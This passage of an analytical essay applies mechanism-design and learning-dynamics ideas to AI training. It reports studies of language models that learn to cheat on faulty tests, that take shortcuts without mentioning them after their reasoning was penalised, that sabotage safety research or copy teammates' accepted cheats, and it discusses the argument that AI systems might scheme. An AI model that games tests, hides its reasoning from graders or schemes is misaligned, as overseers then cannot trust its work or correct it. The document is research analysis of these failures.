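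Debate has an advantage here because it is zero-sum. Once the estimator is at its best response, a small change in its policy has no first-order effect on either side's payoff, so the prover's updates can ignore the estimator's reaction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, which should approximate the right order if the estimator stays close to its best response. But their proof constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists without showing how to train one. The estimator may also be very large, because its size in the theorem grows with the inverse square of the permitted error in payoff. In the example above, this factor alone is about 650 million.

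A different weakness of the theorems for prover–verifier games is that most assume a verifier with zero loss. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible wrong solutions and the verifier rejects 999 of them. It is 99.9% accurate on wrong solutions picked at random, but a sneaky prover that searches well will always find the remaining one. A protocol can therefore be unsound even when the verifier's average error is small. Anil and colleagues tested for such errors by freezing the verifier and training new provers against it. This is a sensible test, but a prover's failure to find a convincing false proof doesn't show that none exists.

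## Do people and learning rules reach the intended equilibrium?

A mechanism with no bad equilibria can still give bad outcomes, because people or algorithms may never reach a good equilibrium. Economists have tested this in the laboratory using Abreu and Matsushima's split decisions and Moore and Repullo's staged challenges.

### Splitting a decision into parts

Sefton and Yavaş recruited 180 people at Pennsylvania State University for two experiments. In the first, pairs of players chose red or blue in each part of a divided game. Matching on red throughout earned each player 480 points, matching on blue throughout earned 240, and players earned nothing for parts where their choices differed. The designer wanted players to choose blue, so whoever chose red earliest paid a fine of 90 points, and both paid if they tied. Each person played 14 paid rounds, each against a new opponent.

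With eight or twelve parts, the fine is large enough to make choosing blue throughout the only rationalizable strategy. With four parts, the fine is too small, because a match on red in one part pays 120. Copying the opponent's sequence is then a best reply, so there are many equilibria.

| Parts | Is all-blue the only equilibrium? | How often players chose all blue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 29 of 30 players in the last round |
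| 8 and 12 | Yes | About 1 in 30 choices in the last seven rounds |

So the only version that gave the designer what she wanted was the one that fails full implementation. In all three versions, players typically chose blue in the first three or four parts and red in the rest, which means blue in all or nearly all of a four-part game. Those players gave up money by choosing blue, since two people who chose red throughout would have earned 390 points each after the fines.

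This was a hard test because the designer was steering players away from the outcome they both preferred. In the second experiment, the designer wanted the outcome that paid both players the most, although the alternative was safer for each. Over the 14 rounds, players chose all blue 43% of the time with four parts and 38% with twelve. With eight parts, all-blue play had disappeared by the last round. Abreu and Matsushima had suggested that a designer could explain the logic to the players, but Sefton and Yavaş chose not to. Changing opponents every round may also have slowed learning.

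### Fines and retaliation

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, tested a mechanism of Moore and Repullo's type. An item is worth 260 to the buyer if the seller has put in high effort. The buyer pays 190 if he reports this value and 175 if he reports 240. If the seller challenges a report of 240, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and can then buy the item for 245. If he does, the seller receives both the price and the fine, 495 in total. If he doesn't, there is no trade and the seller also pays a fine of 250.

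In theory the buyer accepts, because he gains 15. But he has just lost 250, and by giving up that 15 he can make the seller 745 worse off. The paper's online appendix reports that buyers refused legitimate challenges with very high probability. A seller gains from challenging only if the chance of acceptance is above 57%. Sellers challenged only 18% of reports of 240. Buyers expected this, since 82% of them thought such a lie was unlikely to be challenged or never would be. After high effort, they told small lies 54% of the time.

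Fehr and colleagues also lowered all the initial prices by 20, which gave an honest buyer more to lose from a challenge. Small lies fell to 16% after high effort, and sellers challenged 58% of reports of 240. But buyers still refused 80% of legitimate challenges after high effort. Over the first five rounds, the average pair lost a combined 8 points per round, although they could have gained 90 without the mechanism. In the next five rounds, they gained 98.

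To explain these results, Fehr and colleagues model agents who will pay to hurt someone who has treated them unkindly. A buyer willing to give up just over 2 cents to cost the seller a dollar refuses the offer. The researchers prove that a standard mechanism of this kind fails for some retaliatory preferences whenever the price is supposed to vary with the item's value.

Their redesign has both parties report the value at the same time. If the reports differ, the seller pays his fine immediately, before he decides whether to challenge. A refused challenge then costs him less, so with the fines above he needs only a 35% chance of acceptance to make a challenge worthwhile. The fine also gives him a grievance of his own, which makes him more willing to challenge. In the laboratory, Fehr and colleagues found high rates of truth-telling and high efficiency.

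In theory, the redesign makes honesty an equilibrium for a wider range of vengeful preferences, but it can also break full implementation. Fehr and colleagues construct a case where every equilibrium of the old mechanism is honest, but the new one has an equilibrium in which both parties report the same lie, because a seller who contradicts the buyer has to pay the fine. A change that makes people more honest in practice can therefore add a bad equilibrium.

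Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, also use simultaneous reports, in a two-stage mechanism. They prove full implementation under initial rationalizability, which assumes that the agents trust each other's rationality at the start but not necessarily after a surprising move. This avoids one of the strongest assumptions behind Moore and Repullo's mechanism. In their experiments, the new mechanism produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when they had a choice.

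They report that it also performed well when players were slightly unsure of the state. This is an improvement, because *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* found in its experiments that slight uncertainty significantly increased how often buyers under-reported and sellers made false challenges. But Aghion and colleagues' theorem still implies that, for non-monotonic rules, no finite mechanism of this kind is robust to every slight uncertainty about the state.

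### Agents who drift towards better replies

Agents who play repeatedly can try changes and keep those that raise their payoffs, instead of working out an equilibrium in advance. Antonio Cabrales studied such agents in several mechanisms in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information* (1999). He found that simple adjustment leads to equilibrium both in Maskin's canonical mechanism and in mechanisms that rely on more refined equilibrium concepts, but that the result is stable only in Maskin's.

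This is a partial defence of integer games. For adaptive agents, the lack of a solution only means that those who disagree have a reason to keep changing their announcements.

Stability also depends on what agents do when they are indifferent, because a harmless change by one agent can give another a reason to leave the honest equilibrium. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all honestly announce "gas, state 2" in the canonical mechanism. Carol can ask for coal instead without changing the outcome, because under the second rule a lone dissenter doesn't get something she would prefer to gas in state 2. But if she does ask for coal, Alice can disagree as well, name the highest integer and get nuclear power, her favourite.

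Cabrales and Roberto Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in Adaptive Better-Response Dynamics*, ask which rules a designer can implement despite such drift. Their main condition, quasimonotonicity, is a small variation on Maskin's. Suppose outcome *a* is acceptable in one state, and every outcome that an agent ranks strictly below *a* in that state is still strictly below *a* for that agent in a second state. Then *a* must be acceptable in the second state too. This condition is needed because, to keep agents at *a*, the designer must make any change of outcome they could cause strictly worse for them. If those alternatives are still strictly worse in the second state, the agents will stay at *a* there as well.

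With three or more agents, quasimonotonicity is enough if the rule also never selects any agent's worst outcome. The second condition matters because an agent who already has his worst outcome has nothing to lose by changing his message. The energy authority's rule meets both conditions. Solomon's rule fails the second because it gives the child to the mother, which is the impostor's worst outcome. A designer who replaces reasoning with learning therefore still needs a condition like Maskin's.

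### Tolls that follow the traffic

In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002), William Sandholm looks for prices that make the efficient outcome an equilibrium and also lead drivers to it from any starting point, under a broad class of learning processes. The planner doesn't know how much individual drivers value their trips and can't assign them to roads, so she charges each driver for the delay they are currently causing others.

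Suppose 600 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow one that takes 20 + x/10 minutes when x drivers use it. Without tolls, drivers move to the narrow road until 400 of them use it and it also takes 60 minutes. The total travel time is then 36,000 minutes. If only 200 drivers used the narrow road, it would take 40 minutes and the total would fall to 32,000, the lowest possible.

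Each driver on the narrow road slows the others by 0.1 minutes each, so the planner sets a toll worth x/10 minutes of a driver's time:

| Drivers on the narrow road | Travel time | Toll, in minutes | Time plus toll | What drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 40 | Join it |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 60 | Stay put |
| 400 | 60 | 40 | 100 | Leave it |

With this toll, what a driver saves by switching roads almost exactly equals the fall in everyone's total travel time. Gradual learning that moves drivers towards the cheaper road therefore keeps reducing the total until it reaches the minimum, whether they learn by trial and error or by copying one another.

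The planner doesn't need to know how long the wide road takes. If roadworks raise its time to 80 minutes, 300 drivers take the narrow road under the same formula, which is again the efficient number, whereas 400 would take it under a fixed toll of 20 minutes.

The adjustment has to be gradual. Suppose the narrow road is empty one day and all 600 drivers respond by taking it the next. Each then faces 80 minutes of travel and a toll worth 60, so they all leave, and the cycle repeats. The same could happen to AI agents that all make large updates at once in response to each other's old behaviour.

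### Making agents move together

Supermodular mechanisms reduce this kind of overshooting. In a supermodular game, when some agents raise their actions, the others want to raise theirs too, or at least don't want to lower them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that under a wide range of learning rules, play in such games ends up between the lowest and highest equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it.

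Agents who always best-reply to the previous round may not reach an equilibrium, even when it is the only one. For example, let four agents each name a number from 0 to 20, and for each agent let S be the sum of the other three numbers minus 30. Each agent's best reply is 10 − S/2, limited to the allowed range. The only equilibrium is for all four to name 10. If they all start at 12, they go to 7, then 14.5, then 3.25, and end up jumping between 0 and 20.

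Suppose each agent's payoff is minus half the squared distance from that best reply. The designer now adds a payment of kS times the agent's own number, which changes the best reply to 10 + (k − ½)S. At the intended equilibrium S is zero, so she pays nothing. The result depends on k:

| k | Best reply | All start at 12 | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 − 0.5S | Jump between 0 and 20 | None |
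| 0.7 | 10 + 0.2S | 11.2, 10.7, 10.4, … towards 10 | None |
| 1 | 10 + 0.5S | 13, 14.5, … up to 20 | All name 0, or all name 20 |

A moderate payment makes learning converge, but a large one creates new bad equilibria. Laurent Mathevet addresses both effects in *Supermodular Mechanism Design* (2010). He shows how to turn many mechanisms into supermodular ones by adding payments that don't change an agent's expected payoff when the others are honest. He also gives conditions under which the equilibria are as close together as possible or only one remains.

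Yan Chen and Robert Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested this idea with people. They used a game designed to deal with the costs that one party imposes on another, and varied a parameter that makes the game supermodular once it reaches a threshold. Play converged much better at or just below the threshold than far below it. Raising the parameter far above the threshold did not significantly improve convergence further. This fits the example, where k = 0.4 would also make the agents converge, although the game only becomes supermodular at k = 0.5.

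### The same rewards under different learning rules

When several equilibria remain, the learning rule can determine which one agents reach. With bonuses of 3, Winter's two workers have one equilibrium in which both work, with a payoff of 1.7 each, and another in which both shirk, with a payoff of 0.9 each. A worker gains by working only if he is more than 67% sure that his colleague will work.

Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners who usually choose their best reply but occasionally make mistakes tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In a game like this, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. With bonuses of 3, joint shirking is risk-dominant, even though both workers prefer joint work. Bonuses just above 3.33 make joint work risk-dominant. A designer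 who can rely on this kind of learning therefore needs total bonuses of about 6.67, compared with 5 for partial implementation and 7.5 for full implementation.

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, propose a learning rule that selects differently. Each player has a belief about how the others behave, chooses a slightly randomised best reply, and occasionally tests the belief against what the others did. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still explore by drawing a new belief, with probability

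ξ^f(V),

where V is the payoff the player expects, f is an increasing function, and ξ is a small number. Satisfied players therefore explore less. They prove that as ξ shrinks to zero, players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest f(V) among the players as high as possible. If f is the same for everyone, this means the equilibria that are best for the worst-off player.

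In Winter's team, this rule selects joint work. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.01, a worker explores with probability 0.04% under joint work and 1.6% under joint shirking, so joint shirking breaks up far more easily. With bonuses of 3 each, one learning rule therefore favours shirking and another work.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the result to Markov games. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and enough observations to tell different policies apart. Tests must give wrong results much less often than players explore, and each player must be able to hold beliefs that would lead it to act in a way that overturns every other player's beliefs.

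The criterion favours the players, whose interests may conflict with the designer's. Suppose two firms with no costs each choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm produces 4 and earns 16 per period if they compete, but can earn 18 if they collude and produce 3 each. A firm that cheats can earn 20 once. If the firms punish cheating with two periods of competition, the cheater gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the next two periods. Collusion is therefore an equilibrium if firms value next period's profit at more than about 62% of this period's.

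Competing in every period is also an equilibrium, so a regulator who wants competition has partial implementation. But Wang and Wu prove that with patient firms, long enough memories, accurate observation and suitable learning parameters, every outcome that lasts under their learning rule is collusive. When the firms are identical, as here, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of full collusion, even though no firm aims to maximise joint profit. Longer memory never reduces the degree of collusion, except for a small error due to inaccurate beliefs.

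This doesn't prove that ordinary pricing algorithms will collude, because the firms in the model need to know how the game works, change their policies only at agreed times, and sometimes restart the game to collect data. The theorem also describes the limit of very rare exploration, which may take an extremely long time to reach. But it does show that developers can affect the outcome through the learning rule as well as through rewards. For example, giving one player a lower f makes it explore more often, which can favour equilibria where its payoff is higher.

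### Judging a reward by where learning stops

A designer who knows something about the learning process can use standards other than full implementation. She might require every resting point to be acceptable, where a resting point is any behaviour the learning process has no tendency to leave. For a single learner, this requirement is stronger than full implementation if there are bad local optima.

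Suppose one network controls both of Winter's workers and gets a total reward of 4 for success, minus 1 for each worker who works. Its expected reward is 1.2 if neither works, 1.0 if one does and 1.6 if both do. Joint work is the only optimum, so the reward achieves full implementation. But a learner that changes one worker's behaviour at a time can get stuck at joint shirking. If it gradually adjusts each worker's probability of working, it raises one worker's probability only when the other's is above 25%. It therefore ends at joint shirking if both probabilities start at 10%, and at joint work if both start at 50%. Raising the reward for success above 5 prevents the learner from getting stuck at joint shirking.

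The designer might instead require only that learning reach acceptable behaviour from the starting points she considers plausible, even if some resting points are unacceptable. If she first trains the network to imitate teams that work at least half the time, a reward of 4 meets this standard. Rewards that fail full implementation can also meet it. With separate bonuses of 3, two workers who each start with a 90% chance of working will learn to work more, although joint shirking is still an equilibrium. In Sefton and Yavaş's experiment, the four-part game met this standard for the people who played it, but the games with a unique equilibrium did not.

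The weaker standard requires more knowledge, since the designer has to predict both where learning starts and how it proceeds. It also offers less protection over long periods. In Yang and Wu's model, exploration eventually moves players out of every equilibrium, so their starting point stops mattering. If learning never settles, as with the drivers who keep switching roads, the designer has to judge all the behavior that occurs during learning.

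## Which of several equally rewarded policies does AI training produce?

The bonuses, the learning rule and the starting point are enough to predict which equilibrium Winter's two workers reach. Nobody can yet make such a prediction for a large neural network. Researchers have instead trained networks that get similar scores and measured how they differ in other settings. They have also found ways to change which policy training produces without changing the reward.

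### Same score, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the usual kind, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But it ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs where the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first and so doesn't follow from it, as when "the doctor visited the lawyer" becomes "the lawyer visited the doctor". In the training data, sentences that shared their words usually did follow from each other, so a network could score well by checking for shared words.

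D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and also found it in image recognition and medical prediction.

Training runs still differ in this way with much larger models and with reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter open model, on coding problems with incorrect tests that the model could pass only by cheating. In each of five runs, the model learned to cheat almost every time. They then scored the five resulting models for other kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving a user, blackmail or framing a colleague. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, although all five models did about equally well on the training problems.

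Most of Brown and Young's maze agents preferred shape to colour, so chance alone doesn't decide which policy training produces. AISI notes that training runs with identical architectures may end in qualitatively different solutions, some of which memorise while others generalise. It lists as an open question which training conditions, such as learning rate or data order, reliably lead to which solution.

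### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A developer can also accidentally change which policy training selects. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in it they may mention taking a shortcut, such as writing code that only handles the tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied to this reasoning by mistake.

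Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46.

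Consider three responses that all pass the tests:

| Response | Penalty on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | Yes |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | No |
| Solves the task properly | No |

Silent shortcuts and proper solutions earn the same reward, because nothing in the reasoning distinguishes them. The penalty therefore favours both equally over open shortcuts.

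This tie doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common overall. Under the reference-model formula, penalizing only open shortcuts would leave the ratio of silent shortcuts to proper solutions unchanged, so both would become more frequent. A likely explanation is that the model couldn't solve some tasks properly, and on those tasks a silent shortcut earned more reward than an honest failure.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the comparable run was small and not part of any production model's training. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

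### Staying close to the starting model

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model that already has many abilities and habits. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those closest to the starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty for moving away from a reference model uses one version of this divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's answers.

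One of their experiments uses images of handwritten digits. The network earns a reward for naming any even digit when the true digit is even, and any odd digit when it is odd, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 4 and 6 earn the same reward. Suppose the network starts with the probabilities in the first column below. Another column shows the policy closest to these probabilities that always earns the reward. The remaining column shows the result of supervised training, in which the network imitates given answers, if the trainer happens to label every such picture "6".

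| Answer | Start | Closest optimal policy | Always "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from start | 0 | 0.51 | 2.30 |

The closest optimal policy drops the wrong answer and keeps the odds between the right ones at 5 to 1. Reinforcement learning moves towards this policy because it makes rewarded answers more likely, and it can only reward answers sampled from the network itself.

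Shenfeld and colleagues prove that training converges to the closest optimal policy when the reward is 0 or 1 and the set of policies the network can represent is convex, meaning it includes all mixtures of its members. The proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the rewarded answers and fitting the network to them. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a gradient step raises the scores of rewarded answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so 4's lead over 6 would grow even more. In a large network, training on one question also changes the answers to others.

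The experiments mostly support the claim. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When performance on the new task was similar, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervision. Distance from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models.

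Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as a standard method that also discourages wrong ones, so the important factor is that the answers come from the model. In the digit task, supervised training on the closest set of correct labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore choose among equally correct policies by choosing which correct answers to train on.

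These experiments measured forgetting but did not test whether the resulting policies were acceptable. A policy close to the starting model is likely to keep that model's undesirable behaviors as well as its abilities.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the reward. A developer who expects training to reward cheating adds a sentence to the training prompts that requests or permits cheating, then removes the sentence when people use the model. A comparison of three policies shows why this could work. Suppose cheating earns 1 on a set of tasks and honest work earns 0.4.

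| Policy | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheat | 1 | 1 |
| Cheat only when asked | 0.4 | 1 |
| Never cheat | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, only always cheating is optimal. The inoculation prompt makes cheating only on request optimal too. If the designer accepts cheating on request, the inoculation prompt achieves partial implementation, which the ordinary prompt doesn't. It doesn't achieve full implementation, because the model might still learn to always cheat.

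In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in supervised training. In one experiment, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. They added instructions to the prompts, such as one to write code that fails on all other inputs. After training on only these examples with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid C#, worked much worse, so the effect didn't come only from using different prompts in training and testing.

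Inoculation also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. However, inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked.

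The method also works in some reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited a loophole almost every time while the training prompt contained the inoculating sentence, and almost never after it was removed.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) tested whether inoculation could stop cheating from leading to other misconduct. Anthropic trained a model on coding environments it had used for its real products. The model already knew ways to cheat. As it began to use them, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, although training hadn't rewarded either. When a single line in the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, this wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, while the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

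This is strong evidence that a prompt can change which policy training selects. The inoculated and ordinary models behaved almost identically on the rewarded tasks but very differently elsewhere. Jose and Stastny found the same in their environment, where inoculated models that learned to cheat scored about as well on measures of misconduct as models that never had. However, they also cite a replication in which Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

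Some of the misconduct may also remain but appear only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if it had the opposite meaning. "Cheat when asked" and "misbehave whenever the prompt has this form" do equally well in training, and the model may learn something closer to the second. Training on the model's own responses, as reinforcement learning does, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

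### How cheating spreads among agents

A trained model's behaviour may also depend on what other agents have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some agents worked alone, while others could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests.

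Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 4% cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated if it showed an accepted cheat. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where submissions had no labels. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The payoffs don't create both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium, because whatever its teammates do, an agent passes the visible tests by cheating and fails them with an honest solution. An agent that cares only about acceptance should therefore always cheat, and one that cares enough about the rule never should. In Winter's model, by contrast, one worker's effort is worth more when the other works too.

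Imitation explains the results better. Vaid suggests that agents get both a method and apparent permission from the record. In one comparison, 84 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was shown in the record as their own earlier attempt, so agents didn't need to believe anyone else was cheating. Permission mattered even without an example, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The method seems to matter as well, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

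Agents that simply preferred to act like their teammates would have two equilibria, but the experiments don't separate that preference from what agents learn by reading the record. The agents' weights also stay fixed throughout, so they don't learn from rewards, and the results show how one policy responds to different contexts rather than which policy training selects.

Imitation can still make a bad pattern last. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheats, 86% with one, and 94% with three. If four such agents decide independently and start with an honest record, the chance that none of them cheats in five rounds is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%. Once the record contains three cheats, the chance that all four are honest in the next round is about 1 in 77,000.

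Warnings from honest agents can interrupt the spread of cheating if they come early. When the record showed one cheat without a label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2 did. But if the cheat had an "accepted" label, 82% still cheated after a warning. Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem, but within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

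### Counting policies and predicting selection

One way to estimate which of several equally rewarded policies training will produce is to count them. Joe Carlsmith considers such an argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might scheme, meaning behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many different long-term goals could lead a capable system to scheme and so earn high reward, while relatively few goals are the ones its developers intended. Training therefore seems more likely to find one of the others, unless something in it favours the intended goals. Carlsmith doesn't treat training as a random draw from a list of goals, but he thinks the number of goals that could lead to scheming is a reason to give it substantial weight. He put its probability at about 25% for sufficiently capable systems trained with standard methods.

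Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. If a network trained on some yes-or-no questions is given 20 new ones, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer them. All are consistent with the training data, but only one is entirely correct. A random choice would almost always do badly, but networks often do well on new questions, so their architecture and training method must strongly favour some solutions over others. Researchers call this preference inductive bias.

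This refutes the simplest counting argument, which gives every possible solution equal weight, but it doesn't show that inductive bias favours what the designer wants. BERT generalised well to ordinary sentence pairs in all 100 runs, but in some it got every swapped pair wrong. In CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, the agents learned to run to the end of the level. Both results are consistent with a bias towards simple rules, since checking for shared words may be simpler than working out who visited whom. A defender of the counting argument can therefore restate it in terms of bias. If many simple goals produce the same good behaviour in training, a preference for simplicity might still favour an unintended one.

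*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines selection by reward with a prior, meaning how readily each motive arises. A motive gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to reinforce it. Training can therefore favour a desire for a high score, but also a desire for later power if the AI treats a high score as a way to get it. It may equally favour a collection of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. When these motives lead to the same actions in training, they earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on the prior.

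This is more useful than a bare count because it separates two things that a developer can try to change. A larger margin changes what the reward selects, while a different starting model or an inoculation prompt changes what is likely to arise. But researchers can get a numerical prediction from the model only if they can estimate the prior, and nobody has a reliable way to do that for the motives of a large network. They can make better predictions about narrower choices that they can test repeatedly, such as whether an agent relies on shape or colour.

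### Is a good starting model enough?

Partial implementation has a stronger defence than the focal-point one. If a starting model already behaves well and training stays close to it, it may not matter that some bad policies earn the same reward. Vaid's results partly support this. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record showed an accepted cheat, even though cheating was the only way to pass. Models therefore respond very differently to the same opportunity to cheat. But the comparison may depend on the setting, since another study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

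The defence has a weakness even if training works exactly as *RL's Razor* describes. Training keeps the starting odds among the responses that earn the reward, and these may be much worse than the odds among all responses. Suppose a starting model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, and that its cheats always pass:

| Honest attempts that pass | Share of cheats among passing responses |
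|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| None | 100% |

A model that cheats once in a hundred attempts is therefore a good starting point for easy tasks and a poor one for very hard tasks. Developers train on hard tasks because the model can't yet do them reliably.

Before training, a developer can check for cheats that earn full reward by sampling many responses from the starting model and inspecting those that do. If she finds no cheats among 300 of these, she can be about 95% confident that cheats make up less than 1% of rewarded responses on tasks of that kind. She must be able to recognise a cheat, and she would have to repeat the check as training moves to new tasks.

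Tests of a model's general character are less reliable for this purpose. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating in training as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view in conversation and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents. The model's earlier statements about cheating did not predict this change. They tested only one model and one environment, and a larger or better set of documents might work.

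A starting model can also have faults that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who saw only the results for standard questions would consider this a good starting model.

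A good starting model is thus a reasonable way to handle ties when honest work often earns full reward and training is short. It is a poor substitute for a margin when cheating earns more than honest work, because continued training then tends to move the model away from its starting point. The effect can build up over several rounds, since each begins with the model that the last one produced. If the odds of cheating start at 1 to 100 and grow by half in each round, they reach about 58 to 100 after ten rounds.
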